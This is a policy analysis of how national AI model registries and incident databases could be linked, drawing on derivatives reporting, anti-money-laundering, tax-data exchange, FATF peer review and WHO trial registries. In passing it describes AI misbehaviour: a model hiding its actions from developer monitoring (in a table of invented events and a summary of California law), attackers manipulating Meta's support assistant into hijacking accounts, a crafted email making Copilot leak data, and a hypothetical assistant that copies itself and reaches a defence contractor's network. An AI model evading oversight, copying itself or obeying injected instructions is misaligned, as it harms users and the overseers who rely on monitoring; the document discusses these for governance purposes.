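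The 2014 draft had already described these barriers. In Brazil, India, Russia and Turkey, repositories could send data only to national authorities. EU law listed the bodies entitled to see the data, so a new global database would have needed an amendment. Some countries also restricted the purpose, for example by letting a banking regulator have the records only for supervising banks. Such a restriction is hard to apply to a central database, because a repository that sends its records every night can't know who will later read them or for what purpose.

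The FSB has had similar trouble with a related project to collect global data on securities financing, which includes short-term loans backed by bonds or shares. It has finished the technical and governance work, but only one jurisdiction complies fully with the recommendations on collecting the data, while 14 comply partly and nine not at all. The FSB attributes the slow progress mainly to problems with data and computer systems and to confidentiality law, so a good common form evidently isn't enough. For AI registries, the easiest time to write a legal gateway is when legislators create the reporting duty, since getting them to reopen a law later can take years.

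Data quality is a separate problem. When both parties to a trade fall under EU rules, both must report it, and the repositories compare the two reports. A-Team Insight puts trade-level discrepancies at 33.91 percent when the new rules began in 2024, even though professional firms were reporting on contracts they had signed themselves. The EU factsheet for 2025 counts 13.8 billion events in the life of derivatives contracts, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026), so even a small error rate produces many wrong records. An AI registry would have few enough entries for a person to read them all, but it would usually have no second report to compare them with.

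### Suspicious transactions and the problem of volume

Under anti-money-laundering rules, banks report only customers they suspect of laundering money, whereas derivatives firms report every contract. The banks' reports go to a national financial intelligence unit, which analyses them and passes the useful ones to the police. More than 170 of these units belong to the Egmont Group, founded in 1995, which gives them common rules for cooperation and an encrypted network for exchanging information. The units keep separate databases, so a unit that is investigating someone asks a unit abroad what it knows, and generally needs that unit's consent before passing the answer on.

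This avoids double counting, because nobody is trying to produce a total. It works well for questions about a known person or company, and it would work for AI too if an official in Seoul wanted to know whether officials in Brussels had a file on a particular model. But it would not reveal a model that neither side had thought to ask about.

The units' main difficulty is the number of reports. In 2017 the EU's police agency, Europol, found that European units had received almost a million reports in 2014 and that investigators followed up only about one in ten. That share had barely changed since 2006, although the number of reports kept rising, according to Taxlive's *Europol report on anti-money laundering framework*. Europol's director, Rob Wainwright, called the consistent figure "the most surprising thing" in BusinessLIVE's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are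 investigated* (2017).

Because the total number of reports was growing, a steady 10 percent means that investigators followed up more reports each year, and a report that nobody uses at first may help in a later case. The figure therefore doesn't prove that the system fails, as critics often claim. It does suggest that the additional reports were no better targeted than the earlier ones, partly because a bank can be fined for missing a launderer but faces little penalty for filing a needless report.

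The numbers have grown since. The US unit, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 financial year, and Britain's unit received over 870,000 in the year to March 2024. These counts are a poor guide to where the crime is. Britain and the Netherlands alone received more than 65 percent of the EU's reports in 2014, but the Dutch ask for reports of "unusual" transactions, a broader category than suspicious ones. In ACAMS's *Suspicious activity reporting varies significantly across Europe*, including the Dutch unusual transactions more than doubles the average number of reports per bank across the 12 largest European markets in 2017, from 254 to 545.

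AI registries are far from such volumes. If 30 developers each sent a summary every three months, a state would get 120 a year, and two or three analysts could read them all carefully. Incident reports are more likely to become a burden. A company that can be fined heavily for failing to report, but not for reporting too much, has the same reason as a bank to report everything, and it can have software write the reports. If one country counts every blocked attempt at misuse as an incident while another counts only actual harm, the first will look far more dangerous. Reports may also rise after a new law only because companies have become more cautious.

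### One form and one agreement for tax

Tax authorities have gone further than the other two groups by exchanging full records of individual accounts every year in a common format. The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, requires banks and other financial institutions to identify where their customers are tax residents. If a French resident has an account in Singapore, the bank sends the customer's name, address, tax number, account balance and account income to Singapore's tax authority, which forwards them to France.

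Every country uses the same electronic schema. A multilateral agreement supplies the legal basis, so governments don't have to negotiate a new treaty with each partner. Two countries start exchanging data only when both have the necessary laws in place and have listed each other as partners. France could therefore add a new member to its list without renegotiating anything, or leave out one it distrusts.

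Before a country receives any data, experts from the Global Forum, the body that monitors the standard, check whether its law restricts the use of the records and whether its computer systems can protect them. A country that falls short can be required to send data without receiving any. This is probably the most useful idea here for AI registries, because a government that fears leaks can refuse to send its entries to a partner with weak safeguards and still receive that partner's entries.

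Tax authorities first exchanged account information in 2017, eight years after the derivatives promise and about seven years before the product code for derivatives came into use. Well over a hundred jurisdictions now take part. According to the OECD, they exchanged information on about 134 million accounts in 2023, holding almost €12 trillion. The tax authorities' job was easier in one respect, because an account belongs to one bank, which reports it once for each country where the customer is resident. They had also agreed on the schema and the legal basis before the exchanges began.

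### Money that moves to countries outside the standard

The United States is the largest non-participant in the Common Reporting Standard. Its own law, FATCA, makes foreign banks report accounts held by Americans, but the United States gives other governments less information in return than a participant would.

Evidence from before the standard shows what happens when some countries stay out. In *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), the economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied the treaties that the G20 had pressed tax havens to sign from 2009, under which a haven shared bank information on request. They found that the treaties mostly changed where people hid their money. Some depositors moved it to havens with fewer treaties, and there was no significant return of money to the depositors' home countries.

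The Common Reporting Standard has done better, because it is automatic and covers most havens. In *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (2020), Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated that it reduced foreigners' deposits in tax havens by more than a tenth. They also found signs that the United States was becoming a more attractive place to put the money. The standard covers financial accounts but not houses, and Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry estimated that around a quarter of the money that left tax havens in response ended up in property.

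These estimates rest on indirect evidence because nobody has a list of tax evaders, but they agree on the direction. AI developers have similar options. A developer could train a model in a country without a registry, much as a depositor moves money to another haven. Or it could stay put and build a smaller distilled model that falls below the compute threshold, much as a depositor might buy a house to move money out of reportable accounts.

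AI developers have fewer places to go to avoid reporting than bank depositors do, because frontier training needs enormous data centres, while a tax haven needs only secrecy and a few banks. But the United States, which stayed out of the tax reporting standard, is home to most frontier developers, so its absence would leave a far larger gap in a federation of AI registries than it does in tax reporting.

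### Peer review and listing by the FATF

A government can easily join an agreement and then neglect it. The rules against money laundering come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. It cannot fine anyone and relies on peer review. Assessors from other countries read the laws, visit the country, interview officials and bankers, and publish a report with ratings. They assess separately whether a law exists and whether it works. A country can have a well-written law on reporting suspicious transactions and still get a poor rating because its banks ignore it.

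Countries with serious weaknesses agree on a plan with deadlines and go on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list. Members are told to take stronger precautions with countries on a second, harsher list, the black list, and in the worst cases to take countermeasures. North Korea and Iran have been on the black list for years.

The grey list works mainly through private banks. They ask more questions about payments to and from a listed country, and some decide that the business is not worth the extra work. An IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP. The estimate depends on a statistical model of capital inflows without the listing, and listed countries often have other problems that could also reduce inflows. Still, finance ministers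 evidently believe that listing hurts, and several have pushed through new laws to get their countries off the list.

By contrast, much of the FSB's own monitoring depends on what governments report about themselves. By 2022, all FSB members had reported that they had finished setting up frameworks to watch for risks across the whole financial system, and the 2025 review took no further steps to check this. The same review describes a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation" across the G20's reforms. A body that accepts members' own answers will have a good record of the laws they pass but will know little about how well those laws work.

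An AI federation could copy the FATF's separate test of effectiveness. Reviewers would ask a registry to show how it had handled a late filing or an implausible compute figure. Members could then stop accepting filings from a failing registry, and developers in that country would have to file in each market separately. That would put pressure on a small country that wants its registrations recognised abroad.

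A similar list for AI would put much less pressure on the United States or China. The FATF decides by consensus, and it has never put a G7 country on its grey list, even though its 2016 review gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. The United States improved that rating only in 2024. Listing works best against countries that need the other members more than the members need them, and in frontier AI it is mostly the other members who need the United States and China.

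### A training run may leave only one record

In all three systems, someone other than the party with the most reason to hide the activity usually has a record of it. A swap has two parties, so if one fails to report it, the other's report exposes the omission. In the tax system, the bank reports on its customers and has little reason to lie for them. Suspicious transaction reports also come from the bank, not the launderer.

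US tax statistics show that people report income much more accurately when someone else reports it too. The Internal Revenue Service has estimated that taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of their wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from. For income that others report rarely or not at all, the figure is around 55 percent. The two groups of taxpayers differ in other ways, but differences in honesty are unlikely to explain much of such a large gap.

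A developer that trains a model on its own chips and uses it in-house may hold the only record of the run. If it leaves the model out of its filing, no other company's filing will reveal the omission. A developer that rents computing power leaves a second record with the cloud provider, though that record contains little about the model itself. Omissions are therefore hardest to detect among the richest developers, which own the most hardware and can train the largest models in private.

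Money is also easier to add up than model capabilities. Regulators can convert two swaps into dollars and sum them, though they may disagree about exchange rates. Capabilities have no common unit. Two models trained with 10²⁶ operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, and a model that is excellent at chemistry and poor at hacking can't be averaged with one that is the reverse. Shared codes would let officials count registered models and identify entries that describe the same one. To compare the models' abilities, officials would need results from the same tests, run in the same way.

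## Linking incidents to registered models

Officials can learn about a model's abilities from the harm it causes, even without test results. If every incident record named the model involved, officials could link the record to the model's registry entry and notice when a model had done something its developer never reported. They might also discover models missing from the registry. They can rarely do either at present, because the public databases hold thousands of cases but seldom identify the model, and the reports that developers must send to governments are confidential and cover few kinds of event.

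### Four collections of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, depends on volunteers to send in links, mostly to news articles. Editors decide whether each link describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Its definition of an incident includes alleged harms and near misses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by about May 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. The database held just over 750 incidents in September 2024 (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024), and its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

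The OECD's monitor, AIM, is almost entirely automatic. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. They also write the summaries and labels. In mid-September 2026, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. Some of the hazards are remote. One September entry records a bank chief executive's warning about job losses, and another records a forum in Beijing where experts called for talks on military AI.

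AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a hand-curated collection that includes controversies as well as incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify AIID's incidents by cause, severity and type of risk. It collects no cases of its own, so adding its total to AIID's would count the same cases twice.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to merge these collections. They removed AIM's hazards, combined duplicates and were left with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from AIM and 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC. Since AIID had a little over 1,600 incidents at the time, AIAAIC probably holds more than a thousand that AIID lacks.

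### Different counts for the same year

Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm among users in the United States. They searched AIID and AIM for 2024 and 2025, then estimated the true number of such conversations from OpenAI's published figures and surveys of chatbot use.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
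| AIM, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| AIM, individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

AIM's 77 entries shrank to three mainly because newspapers cover the same event repeatedly. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed months after a death is likely to be recorded as a new event. AIID had fewer duplicates, but only six of its 12 entries were individual cases. Three others were safety tests, and three were general accounts, including an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. With those accounts included, the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm.

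If the estimates in the last two rows are right, harmful conversations increased, but the risk in each conversation about self-harm fell by almost half. Anyone who judged safety by the raw AIM count would instead conclude that chatbots were getting less safe. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot.

AIM can also merge unrelated events. One entry dated September 4 combines the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI confirmed in July with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

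Definitions account for other differences. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found 600 incidents affecting American workers in AIM from January 2023 to August 2024, and 57 labour-related incidents in all of AIID. But AIM had marked 35 percent of its 600 as future threats, whereas Ledford chose the AIID cases by hand and left out speculative harms. The ratio of more than ten to one therefore exaggerates the difference between the collections. The imbalance also appears in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents involving children came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from AIID.

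Coverage also depends on which languages editors can read and what they choose to look for. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton, who wrote the roundup, had noticed some manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. The previous roundup describes similar searches of Balkan media. These searches improve the database, but they also mean that a sudden rise in one country's incidents may only reflect an editor's closer search of its press.

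### What the databases miss

Nobody knows how many AI incidents happen, so nobody can calculate what share the databases record. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps a case must pass. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it to somebody who will report it. Then a database has to find the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If 70 percent of cases passed each step, only 12 percent would reach the database (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). The share is much higher for dramatic events in English-speaking countries and much lower for slow harms to people with no access to a journalist. Measuring the overlap between two databases would not reveal the missing cases, because both rely largely on the same news.

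Incident records are also late. Allmendinger and colleagues examined incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They compared the date in the incident database with the date the harm began, where they knew both. The database date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of these incidents it was at least 485 days later. In their filings, the companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

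People may still disagree about how to classify an incident once it is in a database. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four of the eight language models in the study did worse than chance at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, one model matched the human level of agreement, but they tested it on the same ten incidents they had used to rewrite the instructions.

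Other labels are easier to code. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement of 0.73 on the type of harm to children and 0.67 on what had gone wrong, and treated their findings about the latter as provisional. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model code 100 incidents from a detailed rulebook, and its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 across all labels. Facts such as which company supplied a system are evidently easier to code than severity, so they are a safer basis for linking records.

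### One incident in two sets of records

In spring 2026 hackers took over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. The accounts belonged to ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House, among others. The case is Incident 1510 in AIID and also appears in DISC, the dataset that Allmendinger and colleagues built from the merged incidents. They started from the AIID record but coded the case again from the news articles, so the differences below come from how the case was classified, not from separate discovery.

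| Field | AIID | DISC | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 1510 | A01510 | Yes, because DISC reuses the number |
| Date | May 31, 2026 | April 17, 2026 | No, 44 days apart |
| Deployer | Meta and the hackers | Meta | Partly |
| Type of event | Agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse | Security vulnerability or attack on an AI system | Roughly |
| Product | Meta AI support bot | Meta AI support assistant | Yes |
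| Model and version | Not named | Not named | Nothing to compare |

Both dates are defensible, since DISC uses the day the harm began wherever the sources give one. But without the shared number, a program that matched only records dated within a month of each other would treat this as two incidents. The deployer field differs because DISC follows the EU AI Act's definition, under which Meta deployed the assistant and the hackers only exploited it.

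Once Meta has filed with a register of developers, such as New York's, an official could use either record to find the company there, but neither would lead to an entry for a model. Meta can replace the model behind its assistant without renaming the assistant, so the official would have to ask the company which model it was using on April 17.

A chatbot's behavior can differ greatly between model versions. Using OpenAI's data, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's default model responded as intended in about 40 percent of difficult conversations about self-harm until July 2025, about 80 percent in August and September, and 92 percent from October. An incident record that names only "ChatGPT" could refer to the model from any of these periods.

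AIAAIC has a field for the name of the system, but the AI Incident Database (AIID) had none in early 2025, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found only six compatible fields between the two. Better forms will solve only part of the problem, because often only the criminals know which tool they used. AIID groups many such cases under "unknown generative AI tools", including a fake video of Guernsey's chief minister promoting an investment scheme. Officials cannot link these cases to a registry unless an investigator identifies the tool.

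### The OECD's common reporting framework

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 criteria that governments can build into their own forms. Its *AI Incidents* page describes the goal as reporting that is "consistent and interoperable globally". Governments could combine incident records much more easily if they all adopted the framework.

AIM already uses part of the framework. Its entries can include the country, industry, affected groups, type of harm, business function, degree of autonomy and the system's task. These fields are useful for statistics, such as how many incidents affected consumers in finance. None of them identifies a model or its version, so they cannot link an incident to a registry.

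The OECD is also developing a process for people to submit incidents directly, following the framework. This process is a better place than AIM's automatic pipeline to ask for the model and version, because the company that submits a report can look up which version was running, while a journalist seldom knows.

### What developers must report by law

The statutory reports could fill some of these gaps, because developers know which of their models was involved. The deadlines differ, and CSIS notes that those in California and the EU's Code of Practice vary with severity. California usually allows 15 days from the discovery of the incident, and New York usually allows 72 hours, but both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

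Signatories of the EU Code have four deadlines, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

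A short reporting deadline is of little use if the law's definition of an incident excludes the event. In California, unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. However, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

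The table applies these rules to four invented events, assuming that the model falls under both laws.

| Event | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders steal the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report |
| One user dies after a chatbot encourages suicide | Report within 10 days | Probably no report |
| Attackers use the model to destroy a power station's control system, causing $300 million in damage but no injuries | Report within 2 days | No report |
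| During in-house use, the model hides its actions from the developer's monitoring, but causes no damage | Probably no report | Report within 15 days if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

New York rewrote its law to align with California's, so the answers under both laws should mostly be the same. If officials in Brussels and Sacramento compared year-end totals, they would find three reports on one side and one on the other, with no event in common, even though each total would be correct under its own law.

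The contents of the reports differ too. Reports under the EU Code should identify the model involved, which would let the AI Office link them to the model's notification. They should also include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts this detail, already present in a draft of the Code, with the high-level information in public databases. Reports under California's law must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. They don't have to name the model, though a developer might well do so in the description. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53, lists getting enough information about serious incidents among the state's remaining tasks.

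Even within the EU, one serious incident can produce two reports. If it involves a high-risk product built on another company's frontier model, the product's provider reports it to a national authority and the model's developer reports it to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish these reports. As with derivatives trades, both reports would need to carry a shared code so that officials don't count the incident twice.

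### What incidents reveal about capabilities

An incident is good evidence that a model can do at least what it did in that incident, given the same tools and help. In September 2026, AIM recorded Anthropic's disclosure that hostile groups had used Claude to conduct cyber espionage and develop drones. If the model's registry entry listed no cyber abilities, such a report would give an official a strong reason to question the developer.

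Most incidents are less informative about frontier capabilities. Of AIID's 148 additions from May to July, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 12 concern sexual images, and only 11 concern agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse. A convincing fake video no longer requires a frontier model. Jiao and colleagues also found that harm to children occurred more often alongside misuse, weak governance and unsuitable settings than alongside defects in the model. So one model may have more incidents than another simply because it has more users or its customers are careless.

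During a 117-day delay, the developer may update the model several times or withdraw it. The record then helps explain what happened, but officials learn little from it about the models now in use. Statutory deadlines shorten only the part of the delay after the developer discovers the incident.

Above all, incident databases contain almost nothing on abilities that have not yet caused harm. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed only 2 percent of incidents as occurring before deployment. Databases can reduce this gap by accepting demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) does this, with 487 records about AI agents that separately mark whether anyone suffered real consequences. In June 2025, for instance, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, although no customer is known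 to have lost any.

Of the 487 records, 285 came from research demonstrations or from people who disclosed a weakness responsibly, and only five of those involved real harm. A database limited to harm would have left out the other 280. However, outside researchers can demonstrate weaknesses in products on sale, such as Copilot, but not in models that developers use only in-house.

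## Choosing the data fields

Outsiders cannot test models that developers use only in-house, so most of what officials learn about those models will come from a form that the developer fills in. Governments that want to combine their registries therefore need to agree on the form's core fields, a small set that every registry would record in the same way. McKernon and colleagues proposed eleven groups of information and a further twelve optional items about the company, such as its insurance and number of employees. The EU's annexes, the American state laws and China's filings add more. Only a few of these would help officials tell which frontier models exist, who controls them, what they can do, how fast that is changing or what has gone wrong.

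### How WHO joined clinical trial registries

Medicine already links national registries through a short shared form. Researchers register clinical trials, which test treatments on people, in many countries, and WHO runs a platform where anyone can search the registries together. Without it, a doctor looking for every trial of a drug would have to search each registry separately. According to PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, the platform periodically collects a standard set of data from accredited registries and does not register trials itself. About twenty registries supply data, including those of China, India, Iran and the United States, so political rivals can evidently share a form, at least when the entries are public.

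The form is WHO's Trial Registration Data Set, the minimum information a registry must hold before a trial counts as fully registered. An earlier version had 20 items. The current one has 24, because WHO added ethics review, completion date, summary results and a statement on sharing patients' data. Registries can add other fields, but their versions of the shared fields must match WHO's. UMIN, a Japanese network that runs one of the registries, found that its two title fields did not match and replaced them with four in 2019.

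Several of WHO's definitions would work for AI with few changes. Each trial has one main number and as many secondary numbers as it needs, each listed with the authority that issued it. SPIRIT, a group that sets standards for trial plans, gives the record of a trial that researchers registered with the American registry in June 2010. The record also includes the sponsor's own code, a European number, and numbers from British and German registries, so an official who knows any one of the five identifiers can find the others. Researchers can record a drug that has no generic name under a company code, then replace the code once the name exists. An AI developer could do the same with an internal build number.

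WHO's rule on outcomes is even more useful. Researchers must name each outcome and say how and when they will measure it. WHO's example is depression, measured by the Beck Depression Score 18 weeks after treatment ends. Researchers have to register the trial before the first patient enrols, which makes it harder to choose whichever measure later looks best. Developers could likewise name their main capability tests before they run them.

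The comparison is weaker on incentives. Medical journals such as Annals of Health Research, which published *Clinical Trial Registration*, will not consider a trial unless the researchers registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. Researchers register because they need to publish. AI companies have no equivalent need, and many of the facts in their entries would have to stay confidential.

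### Five tests for a field

A field should pass five tests before it goes on the shared form:

- Need: does the answer to one of the visibility questions depend on it?
- Held: does the developer already have the information?
- Comparable: would two developers understand the field in the same way?
- Checkable: could an official find evidence against a false answer?
- Leak: how much harm would follow if the answer became public?

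Suppose each field can score up to two points on each test. On the last test, a field scores two if a leak would be harmless and zero if it would be dangerous. The score for need counts double, so the maximum total is 12. A field that scores zero on need is excluded, whatever its total.

That last rule removes many of the easiest fields. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists seven items for the transparency reports of all frontier developers, and only the release date directly answers one of the visibility questions. Without the rule, a model's supported languages and its capability results would tie at eight points. The languages would get full marks on every test except need, while the capability results would lose points because they are hard to compare and dangerous to leak. But an official could not judge the model's capabilities from a list of languages alone.

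Two other candidate fields, architecture and parameter count, would add little. *Annex XI* (2024) of the EU AI Act requires developers to document both. McKernon and colleagues wanted both in the registry too, with the parameter count accurate to within 10 percent. They also had to ask for the average number of parameters in use, because some models use only a small fraction at a time. Officials who have compute figures and test results would learn little from either count. A description of the architecture is a worse choice, because developers guard it closely, few officials could interpret it, and rivals could learn from a leak. Developers can keep this information in their own files and provide it if a regulator asks.

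Almost every field is hard to verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A registry can still partly check a field if the reported activity leaves traces elsewhere, such as a cloud provider's invoices or a public release.

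### Model, version and parent

Officials need a shared code for each model before they can combine any other data from the registries. A developer could create the code when it starts training the model and use it in every country, as firms do with the codes for derivatives trades. The code would identify the trained model, whatever names the company later gives to the products built on it. Each registry could keep its own number as a secondary identifier.

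The code should be random, because if developers numbered their models in order, outsiders could count the unreleased ones. A company whose public models were numbered 3, 7 and 12 would have made at least nine others. Allied statisticians used similar reasoning in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers.

Naming the model does not identify everything that acted in an incident. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself and works with other companies' models to improve a slow internet connection. Together they end up using a defence contractor's network. An AI identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody will admit that the build is theirs. A model registry could not show which copy did what, and registering every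 copy would be absurd. But if developers had to list their builds, an official could find out in minutes whether any company had filed that one.

Developers change their models often, so the form also needs a rule for which versions to report. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial. If two companies made the same changes in a year, one might report five versions and the other none.

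McKernon and colleagues would require a complete new filing when a model's compute, training data, dangerous abilities or size changes by 20 percent. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name. This sensibly limits paperwork but leaves a loophole. If each version uses 19 percent more compute than the last, none requires a complete filing, even though the fourth new version uses about twice the compute of the original (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0). Officials can close the loophole by comparing each new version with the last one that had a complete entry. In this example, the second new version would then require a complete filing.

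Registries should keep the old entries. There is a precedent in the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories must keep every earlier version of a model's documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*).

The parent field gives the code of the model that the developer started from. It is needed mainly to avoid counting compute twice. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to turn it into a coding model. If both entries give the full total, officials who add them up get 4.05 × 10²⁶, almost double the true figure of 2.05 × 10²⁶. If the second entry names its parent and lists only the added compute, the sum is right. For a distilled model, the developer should also name the larger model that it learned from, since officials could not judge its abilities from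 its small compute figure.

### The responsible company and the places where the model runs

The legal entity is the easiest field to fill in and check. It should be the company that can change the model or shut it down, listed under its financial identifier if it has one. China's public list already names the responsible company, and New York's register will too once the law takes effect in January 2027.

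A second field should record the countries where the developer trained the model, stores its weights and runs it, and which outside companies can run it on their own. No registration duty now in force requires this information in a standard form. Governments need it because a developer's home country may be able to question the company but have no authority over a data centre abroad. The shared form needs only country names, because the address of a building that holds valuable weights would help thieves more than it would help foreign officials.

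### Training compute and how the developer counted it

Most of the thresholds use compute, so developers already have to calculate it. But there can be several defensible totals for the same model. Suppose a developer used these amounts:

| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.12 × 10²⁶ |
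| Generating synthetic training data | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1.22 × 10²⁶ |

The model's pretraining compute alone is below the American threshold of 10²⁶, but California also counts later training, which puts the model above it. The state's definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, so two honest developers could count it differently. The solution is to record each stage in a separate field and let every registry calculate the total its law requires.

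McKernon and colleagues would accept a total within 10 percent of an independent assessment. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but a developer whose true total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ could report 9.5 × 10²⁵ and appear to be below the threshold.

A compute figure also means little without a date. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight to nine months. If it halves every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. An official who compared only the two figures would think the newer model was much weaker.

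### Dates and access status

The form needs dates for the start and end of training, the first internal use and the release. Registries could accept a planned date and later replace it with the actual one, as WHO does for the enrolment of the first patient.

The first internal use is the hardest of these to define, and the American state laws don't help because they leave "extensive" use undefined. A better definition would be the first day anyone outside the team that built and tested the model could use it for ordinary work. Companies control access with user accounts, so they should be able to find that day in their records.

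Officials could then measure how far developers' private models are ahead of the ones they sell. If a company began using a model on March 1 and released it on August 15, its staff had 167 days of access to abilities that nobody else could buy. Governments could compare that gap across successive models to see whether companies were keeping their best systems to themselves for longer.

Access status should be a choice from a fixed list:

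- in training or testing
- internal use
- access for named outside organisations
- public access through the developer or its partners
- open weights
- withdrawn

A developer could tick more than one option, and would say how many organisations have access if it is limited. A separate option for outside testers would avoid a common confusion about what counts as deployment. In California, sharing a model with another party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, so a developer could truthfully call a model undeployed while a dozen testing firms had access. McKernon and colleagues asked more detailed questions about openness, such as whether users can get the training data and source code. For visibility, the weights matter most, because the developer cannot withdraw the model once they are public.

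### Why a score needs its test conditions

Developers have plenty of test results. The EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes model evaluations as integral throughout "the entire model lifecycle", so signatories should have results from well before release. But a score reported on its own can mislead even when it is correct.

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is an example. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

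| Setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | What a registry would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's highest figure | 100% | 79% | Astra ahead by 21 points |
| Standard setup for both | 70.3% | 79% | Fable ahead by 8.7 points |

If a registry's form had only one box for the score, companies would probably enter the top row, the adapted run, since they like to report their best result. That result is legitimate, because it shows what Astra can do when somebody builds suitable software around it, as a determined customer or attacker would. The form should have a box for each run, because the standard run is better for comparing models and the adapted run is better for judging how dangerous a model could be.

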